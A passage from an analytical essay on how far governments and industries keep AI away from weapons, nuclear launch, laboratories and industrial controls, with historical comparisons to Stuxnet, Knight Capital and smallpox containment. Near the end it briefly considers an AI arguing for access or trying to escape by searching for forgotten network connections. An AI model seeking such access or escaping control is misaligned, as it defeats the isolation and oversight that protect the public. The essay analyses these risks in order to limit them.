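Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, writes as if the armed forces were in a prisoner's dilemma. The government now calls his department the Department of War. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, he declared that "speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. Among other things, he ordered:

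- the deployment of new commercial models within 30 days of their public release
- a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute
- a funding review for military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI
- a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"

Planning a campaign requires a very different level of access from carrying out a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the US Defense Department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini and that staff can use it for tasks such as research and writing documents. At that level, AI only gives answers that people read. An army benefits from better paperwork whatever its rivals do, so rivalry isn't needed to explain these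 uses. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put another commercial model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, which have a full physical interface, but it requires senior officials to review many of them and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander might satisfy it by thinking carefully before launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons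 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means either.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the standard more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to record how it chose its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also give new work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds.

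The administration has kept pushing the military to adopt AI faster, including through a presidential order in June (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to start operating by October 2027. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. But many military drones have a remote pilot, so a large drone force may not include many weapons that choose their own targets.

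Human approval may also become a formality even while it is still required. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. An officer with a few seconds to approve each target is in a worse position than the waterworks manager, who has time to look up the safe range.

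Hegseth's ranking of the risks makes most sense for weapons whose failures would do little harm compared with losing a battle, and much less sense for a system that could start a war by attacking the wrong country's ships, because that would also endanger the system's owner.

### A supplier that refused

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI from private companies, which can try to set their own limits on its use. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

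In late 2025 the department demanded terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

The Pentagon's best argument was that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule an elected government about how to fight a war. One official said that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time to ask for exceptions, which would be unworkable during a battle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

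On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. The two threats seem inconsistent. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

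Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and found no sign that officials really expected sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

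At a hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She meant that this gave the government reason to be wary of Anthropic as a supplier. But Anthropic had argued for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons on much the same ground, that nobody can fully predict what it will do.

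The dispute was about permission, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon has connected to its weapons. It is better evidence about whether one company can limit a government's access to AI. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its model in these ways, but it couldn't stop the military from using another company's. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired.

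In this case, a government punished a company for insisting on two limits on AI's access, although most proposals for such limits rely on governments to impose them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI. They fear that the powers a government would need to stop dangerous AI from spreading would keep growing. The episode also suggests that a government could use such powers to widen AI's access.

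### Drones in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, radio jamming is the main reason for connecting AI to weapons. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but the enemy can often block the signal as the drone nears its target. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that keeps steering after the signal fails. Typically, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software guides the drone for the last few hundred metres.

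Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army that needs ten hits must launch about 50 to 100 ordinary drones, but only about 13 or 14 with autonomous navigation. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because each army gains from the technology whatever the other does, and neither can expect the other to give it up during a war.

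A drone of this kind has a physical interface, because software moves its controls without anyone approving each turn, though a person has still chosen the target. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could also find and choose its own targets. An enemy's description of a weapon is not ideal evidence, but this would be a small technical step, since software that can follow a tank in a video can probably also find one.

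The hardware of these weapons also limits the harm they can do, as the small pump does at the waterworks. A drone with a few kilograms of explosive and half an hour of battery life can kill people, but it can't destroy a city, whatever its software does. An army can lose that protection by building larger drones or letting one program direct thousands of small ones.

### China's army and factories

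China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and in September 2025 its army paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and four-legged robots through Beijing. A parade is good evidence of what a government wants its rivals to believe, but not of how much the machines can do without an operator.

At United Nations talks in 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Connecting AI to such a weapon would clearly endanger its owner, so hardly any general would want one, and countries could accept the ban without giving up much. The ban would not cover the autonomous weapons that militaries find more tempting.

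China is also encouraging civilian connections on a large scale. In August 2025 its government set a target for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed and don't need a modern AI model. But a factory that already has robots can give AI a physical interface more cheaply than one that has to buy them.

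Rivalry with the United States may influence how much Beijing spends on these programmes, but a Chinese factory that saves money by using AI would still save it if no American factory did the same. Each country also has its own reasons to keep its factories safe, as it does with nuclear power stations, so neither would need a treaty before acting.

### State laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data to AI models that can form and test hypotheses. It gave the department 240 days to review which of its laboratories had robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing". In December 2025 the department opened an automated laboratory for growing microbes, built by Ginkgo, at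 one of its sites in Washington State. The same month, the British government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, which planned to open an automated laboratory for new materials in Britain.

The American programme has military ties. The Department of Energy also runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and Hegseth's AI strategy commits the Pentagon to supporting and using the Genesis Mission's central computing platform. A rival would find it hard to tell whether an AI was being used to develop batteries or explosives.

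In most research, a country benefits from connecting AI to laboratory robots whether or not its rival does the same, because it makes discoveries sooner. Experiments with dangerous germs are an exception, because an escaped infection would probably reach the people around the laboratory first. This gives a government a selfish reason to keep AI away from such work or to supervise it closely. Separate rules for different experiments would therefore be easier to sustain than a general ban on connecting AI to laboratories.

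### Nuclear launch

Governments have gone furthest in ruling out AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Commitment | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Policy, which a later president can change |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A joint position, not a treaty |
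| December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions | American law, but only as a statement of policy |
| June 2026 | A ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Draft bill that a Senate committee approved |

Britain and France made a similar commitment to the American one in 2022. Russia has not publicly matched it.

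Nuclear launch comes closest to the stag hunt because a country that automates it has so much to lose from a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If a computer had launched the Soviet missiles in response, the Soviet Union would probably have been destroyed along with the United States. The few minutes saved by automating launch aren't worth that risk unless a country expects to lose its weapons before anyone can order their use.

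The Soviet Union feared that an attack could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if the leadership was killed. They instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Even a government that badly wanted guaranteed retaliation chose to keep people involved. Missile submarines reduce the pressure to automate, because a country whose submarines can survive an attack has time to decide how to respond.

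Nobody can verify these commitments. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but they can't tell from outside whether a launch order requires a person, and a government could change the software the day after they left. This weakness would be fatal if a government gained a large advantage by being the only one to automate, but it matters less here because each government has its own reasons to keep a person in charge. Those reasons could weaken in a crisis, when a government most fears a surprise attack and its rival most needs reassurance.

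An AI with no physical interface could still contribute to a nuclear war, because the person who makes the decision may depend on AI for the facts. If an AI wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, human control might add little protection. The Biden and Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy of 2022 is better against this risk because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. The Senate draft is narrower, and the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which one senator had proposed separately.

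### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed account of how rivalry between states might limit AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They start from the premise that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself and will worry when a rival gains power. A government might then accept a very large risk of losing control of its AI because losing to the rival seems even worse.

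They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times as high.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect a voluntary pause to solve this, because armies want many of the capabilities that would trigger a pause and nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. They think the threat of sabotage could work instead. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might not be able to control, its rivals could disrupt the project. They might corrupt its data, attack the data centre's cooling or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks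 and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

Sabotage makes it less attractive to go ahead alone. Suppose a country in the prisoner's dilemma would get 4 by going ahead, but only 2 if its rival sabotaged the project. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, the country can expect 4 − 2*s*, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint whenever *s* is above a half. A credible enough threat would therefore make restraint stable even between countries that don't like each other.

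Whether the threat is credible depends on what each side can see. Everyone would recognise a nuclear explosion, but a government may not know how close a rival's project is to a dangerous system, or agree with its rival about where the danger begins. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are so unpredictable that secret sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. By the same reasoning, a government could mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate. They recommend that states make their threats clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. These measures would help, but rivals would have to agree on much of this while planning to sabotage each other.

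Even if it worked, this kind of deterrence would mostly restrain the most ambitious projects. It wouldn't keep ordinary AI away from weapons, and Hendrycks and his co-authors don't want it to. They advise states to secure their drone supplies and to use AI in military command and hacking. They would put less weight on human approval for minor engagements, since officers might end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", but insist on it for severe or escalatory attacks. This relies on someone recognising in advance which attacks could escalate, and a minor engagement near a disputed border might escalate unexpectedly.

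Some of the weapons they describe would also make it harder to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. They suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where submarines are. A country that could no longer hide its submarines would have less time to decide whether an attack was real, and so more reason to let a computer decide.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

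Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a "race" and an "AI arms race". In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued that such language is dangerous even if no race is under way. They argued that it can start one by encouraging governments to cut corners on safety and by making cooperation look naive. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and by the time satellite photographs revealed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, the United States was already building a much larger force.

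Talk can't create a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make cooperation fail in a stag hunt. A country that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of holding back can expect a payoff of 2.8 from holding back and 2.6 from connecting. If the rival's speeches lower that estimate to 40%, the expected payoffs become 2.2 and 2.4, so the country connects, although the technology hasn't changed. The forecast of a race then brings about the race, just as the forecast of the bank's failure ruined the bank.

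Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that states compete because they can't rely on anyone else for protection, however they describe the competition. That seems right about the drones in Ukraine, where jamming would have pushed both armies towards autonomy even if nobody had mentioned an arms race. The objection that such talk drives competition is more convincing for systems that don't exist yet, because governments must judge their rivals mostly by what they announce. A Chinese planner who reads in Hegseth's public strategy that speed matters more than imperfect alignment has good reason to expect less American restraint.

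## How long isolation has lasted in other technologies

Limits on AI's access may have to last for decades, and advanced AI has not existed that long, so most of the evidence on how long people keep dangerous systems isolated comes from older technologies. Industrial control systems are the closest comparison because they run the pumps, valves and circuit breakers that many people want to keep AI away from.

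### Why operators connected their plants

Engineers designed most control equipment to run reliably for years and gave little thought to intruders. *Time-to-Lie* (2024), a paper on decoy control systems, reports that operators used to keep these systems apart from each other and off the internet, and relied on the systems' obscurity for security. Many controllers will therefore obey any command that reaches them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports that one widely used protocol (a set of rules machines use to exchange messages) has no way to check who sent a command.

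This was reasonable when someone had to be in the building to send a command. But isolation was expensive. If a town has 30 small pumping stations, and each takes an hour a day to drive to and check, that is 30 hours of work a day, or about four full-time jobs. A mobile link at each station could replace most of that work. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) notes that control devices often sit in unstaffed pump houses, substations and remote well sites, where a mobile connection may be the only option. Equipment suppliers also wanted links so they could fix faults without sending anyone.

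Billing was another reason to connect. A pipeline company charges customers for the fuel they take, so its accounts department needs meter readings. Operators could also save money by running a whole network from one room, for example by pumping when electricity was cheap.

Billing needs readings from the plant but doesn't need to send it commands. For such cases, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a one-way optical link, which can only carry data out. An AI adviser at the waterworks could get its sensor readings this way without having a route to the pumps. Remote maintenance is harder to make safe because it has to let someone change things from a distance.

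Control equipment also tends to stay in use longer than it stays isolated. According to Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), it can remain in service for 20 to 30 years. A controller installed on a closed network in 2000 may still be running a pump today, long after somebody attached a modem to it. Safer versions of almost every common protocol exist, but few operators have switched to them, partly because new hardware is expensive and they don't want to disrupt a working plant.

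### Counting exposed devices

Several groups scan the internet and count the control devices that answer. Rodda and Mavroudis searched the records of Shodan, a commercial scanning service, for 15 common protocols. Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, counted the internet addresses that responded each month. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared the number of devices with his count from three years earlier. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) gives a far higher figure, from research with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory.

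| Date | Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Kopriva | Devices in the records of two scanning services | 74,200 to 80,800 |
| April 2024 | Kopriva | Devices, compared with 2021 | About 30,000 more |
| 2024 | Censys | Hosts, meaning computers that answer | About 129,000 |
| 2024 | Palo Alto Networks | Devices "related" to industrial control | Nearly 20 million |
| 2025 | Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices using 15 protocols | 68,243 |
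| 2025 | Umbelino | Addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Early 2026 | Censys | Hosts | About 134,000 |

The counts differ mainly because the methods differ. Umbelino may count one device several times, since many devices change their address often. Rodda and Mavroudis miss devices with unusual settings, and their total includes some decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Palo Alto Networks' figure is more than 100 times as high as any of the others, so it probably uses a much broader definition. The company also reports that the number more than tripled in a year, while Censys found a rise of about 4% between 2024 and early 2026 and Umbelino found little change during 2025. Censys, Bitsight and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Roughly 100,000 or 200,000 devices are probably exposed, and the number now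 seems to be growing slowly, if at all.

These figures don't show what share of control systems is still isolated, because hardly any country knows how many such systems it has. Isolation has failed in a great many places, but it may have held in most. Many of the exposed devices control heating and lighting in buildings, so a fault in them would do less harm than one at a power station.

Owners often don't know their equipment is exposed. About 70% of the hosts Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered owner of the address is usually a telephone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to warn the town that runs it. In July 2026 CISA warned that attackers had reached exposed controllers at American water systems, locked out the operators and disconnected the devices. Some towns had to tell people to boil their water, and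 some plants ran by hand for long periods. CISA added that operators' records may not include modems installed by suppliers or contractors. The link the technician set up between the waterworks' office and its pumps, so he could check them from home, would have been missing from the records too.

Operators can also undo connections. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four kinds of equipment that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown interest in, and found that their internet exposure fell by between 2.8% and 30.9% in nine months. Europe's share of all exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, or from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000 based on Censys' totals. Stricter European security rules may have helped, but Censys cautions that its data can't establish this.

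### Natanz, Ukraine and Colonial

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee took some comfort from three attacks on infrastructure. The victims' networks were connected to physical equipment in very different ways.

The control systems at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, had no internet connection, but a malicious program called Stuxnet, which many people attribute to the United States or Israel, appears to have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that it must have arrived on a removable drive, which the plant's own staff could have carried in without knowing. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plant had at most about 8,700, and roughly 10% broke in a normal year, so Iran lost more than a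 year's usual number within a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet a likely cause but couldn't rule out bad manufacturing.

Iran recovered by installing new centrifuges, which it could do quickly because the plant's designers had expected frequent breakages. Its output of enriched uranium even rose during those months. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the same researchers later judged that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion without stopping enrichment. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* rejects the claim that Stuxnet stalled the nuclear programme, and the Cato Institute, a Washington research organisation, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. The air gap at Natanz failed, but the damage was limited. An AI with no link to a control room could similarly cross an air gap if engineers carried its programs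 inside.

Ukraine's electricity companies had connected their substations themselves so that staff could operate them remotely. On 23 December 2015, attackers used those remote controls to cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. CISA says the American government attributes the attack to the Russian state. Workers went to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the circuit breakers. According to SANS, an organisation that trains security specialists, they restored all service within three to six hours. Two months later, the companies were still operating under constraints.

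In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, Robert M. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) call the Ukrainian power cuts the first publicly acknowledged ones to result from a cyberattack. They rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the cuts were short and reached a small share of consumers. But SANS warned that companies relying more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

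In May 2021, an attack locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company then shut down the pipeline itself in case the attackers reached its controls. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel for the American East Coast, and many petrol stations ran dry as drivers panic-bought. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) records the testimony of the chief executive, Joseph Blount, who decided to pay the attackers about $4.4 million in bitcoin. American authorities later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins.

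Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that Colonial ran some parts of the pipeline by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring. Its executives concluded that paying the ransom and restarting the computers would be faster. The pipeline was running again within days.

The software that locked Colonial's computers had no physical interface with the pipeline. A person decided to stop the flow, but the attack still led to a fuel shortage across several states. If such a shortage counts as serious harm, this is good evidence that software can be harmful without controlling anything physical. People planned the attack, but an AI that broke into the same business computers could have led the company to make the same decision.

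All three victims recovered, which supports Lee's description of such attacks as a nuisance. They recovered with the help of spare centrifuges, workers who could close a breaker by hand, and a criminal gang willing to take payment. A company saves money by cutting spares and workers who can operate equipment by hand, so the next recovery could be slower. AI already does some of the work in attacks on infrastructure, and an attacker who wanted destruction would have no reason to accept a ransom.

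### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

As Gwern described, competition over speed has removed people from many individual decisions in share trading. On 1 August 2012, a fault in trading at that speed cost Knight Capital a large amount of money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, reconstructed the morning's events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

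A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight trading servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, an old program on that server began buying and selling shares to fill customers' orders and kept trading after the orders were complete. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight saw an unusual position building up soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen lagged and didn't show the firm's limits. Before trading began, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails about an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the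 fault to those servers.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked the account to anything that could stop trading. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate of growth, the account would have passed its limit in about one second, too fast for any person to react but not for a simple automatic stop. Companies that let AI agents act freely and rely on someone to watch them face a similar risk.

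Regulators responded to fast trading mostly with automatic limits and did not try to have people make each decision again. A 2010 SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block mistaken or excessive orders before they reach the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under that rule.

American exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which regulators introduced after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The two shorter pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges used these breaks four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The circuit breakers would not have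 stopped Knight, because its trades moved the prices of particular shares and not the whole market.

Circuit breakers also remove the competitive reason to keep trading, because every firm has to pause at the same time. This works because nearly all trades pass through a few exchanges under one regulator, and because a 15-minute pause seldom hurts anyone. AI agents don't act through a common exchange, and a town that uses AI to run its water supply can't shut off the water whenever the AI behaves strangely.

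### Two freezers of smallpox

The smallpox virus is among the best examples of isolation that has largely lasted. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories in several countries still had the virus. Over the next few years they destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two high-containment laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. For about forty years, those two countries have been the only ones officially allowed to keep the virus, and nobody is known to have caught smallpox in that time.

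An accident had made other laboratories more eager to give up their stocks of smallpox virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, though nobody ever established for certain how it reached her.

The separation has also had serious lapses. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at a government research site near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and two of them still contained live virus. Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union, one of the virus's two official holders, had secretly produced it in bulk as a weapon.

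Germs that more people want to study have been harder to contain. Within a year of the 2003 SARS epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing accident led to nine cases and one death.

Smallpox is easier to contain partly because only two laboratories have to prevent an escape. Similarly, two owners could keep every AI disconnected more easily than 100 could. Smallpox has stayed in so few places mainly because hardly anyone gains from having it. Hardly anyone gains from letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons either, which is one reason to expect promises about AI in nuclear command to last longer than most.

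### How AI compares

| | Industrial control systems | Automated trading | Smallpox samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained from connecting or spreading them | Operators and suppliers, and customers through lower bills | The fastest firms | A few researchers and, secretly, weapons programmes |
| Who bore the loss | Operators, and customers without power, fuel or clean water | Mostly the firm at fault, and some other traders | Laboratory staff and potentially everyone |
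| Whether a breach was visible | A power cut was, but an exposed device often wasn't, even to its owner | Yes, within minutes | An infection was, but a hidden sample wasn't |
| Who could punish it | National regulators and courts, though many attackers were abroad | A financial regulator with power over every broker | National governments, since the WHO can inspect but not punish |

Most commercial AI is more like industrial control systems than like the smallpox virus. Many separate owners can save money by connecting it, customers may bear much of the loss if something goes wrong, and a forgotten connection can go unnoticed for years. If AI follows the pattern of control systems, its isolation will probably erode gradually and unevenly, leaving some systems well protected and others open to anyone who looks for them. A ban limited to a few very dangerous connections that offer little profit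 has a better chance of lasting.

Like automated trading systems, AI agents act quickly, and one fault can repeat thousands of times before anyone understands it. But Knight Capital bore most of its loss and had to answer to a regulator that could see its trades. If a company's AI poisons a town's water, the company may not pay for all the harm, and a regulator may have no record of what the AI did.

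Like a virus, an AI model can multiply after it escapes. But AI models are much harder to confine to two places, as was done with smallpox, because thousands of companies want to use them and anyone can copy a published model. A government that wanted to treat an AI model like smallpox would have to start before the model spread and give up most of the model's economic value.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that none of the older systems tried to gain access. A pump controller can sit in a shed for 25 years without doing anything to get itself connected. Smallpox can spread, but it can't plan. Stuxnet comes closest, since it spread from computer to computer and acted without further orders, but people had chosen its target and supplied all the information it needed. An AI adviser could argue for being connected to the pumps, and an AI trying to escape could search continuously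 for forgotten network connections. The record of older technologies therefore probably overstates how long such an AI would stay isolated.

This history may be too discouraging a guide to AI systems that don't seek access. The attacks on Natanz, Ukraine and Colonial are famous because something went wrong, while plants that stayed isolated without trouble get little attention. Plant owners also know much more about the risks of connection than they did when they first attached modems to their pumps. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised them to practise running or shutting down a plant as if its control system were "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". CISA had human intruders in mind, but a waterworks could use the same drill to prepare for an AI that turned against it.

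## Which civilian rules limit what AI systems may control

Most civilian limits on what AI may control are either advice or rules that don't apply yet. For example, CISA can advise a waterworks to practise running its plant by hand, but can't require it. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law against connecting an AI system to physical equipment. The binding limits apply to particular industries, such as driving and electricity, and some of them don't mention AI.

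Governments have paid more attention to how companies build and test AI models than to what those models may control. These are separate matters, because even a well-tested model can poison a town if someone connects it to a pump that can deliver a poisonous dose.

### Safety components in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on AI in infrastructure. Its high-risk categories include AI meant for use as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers will have to manage the risks of these systems, document how the systems work and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. Operators will have to follow the maker's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the systems. A town could still let an AI set the chlorine doses in its water if the maker and operator met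 these requirements.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

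Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, says that the infrastructure category covers only operators that governments have designated as "critical entities". Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A private water company therefore has a reason to connect its AI in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Control equipment can stay in service for decades, so the exemption could last a long time, although replacing the AI model might count as a significant change.

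The July amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. The definition no longer covers AI that a company uses solely for non-safety purposes, such as automation or saving energy, unless its failure would endanger health. A system that controls chlorine doses is therefore probably a safety component, even if the town bought it to save money.

Whether an AI adviser would count as high-risk is less clear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that adjusts traffic lights, which is high-risk, and one that warns grid operators of a likely power cut, which is not, partly because the operators decide what to do. A system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutting the grid down, but not if it reports the anomalies for a human operator to check. A utility might struggle to tell these two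 uses apart. Excluding advisers also relies on people catching their mistakes, which is doubtful when a system has been right for years.

For most infrastructure systems, the maker certifies its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. However, each country decides to what extent it fines its public authorities, which own many waterworks.

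### Advice for control rooms

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. They also recommend that operators:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions
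- send data out of the control network for the AI to use, without giving the AI a permanent way in
- decide in advance when the plant should go back to ordinary automation or manual control
- make suppliers disclose any AI features and let the operator turn them off

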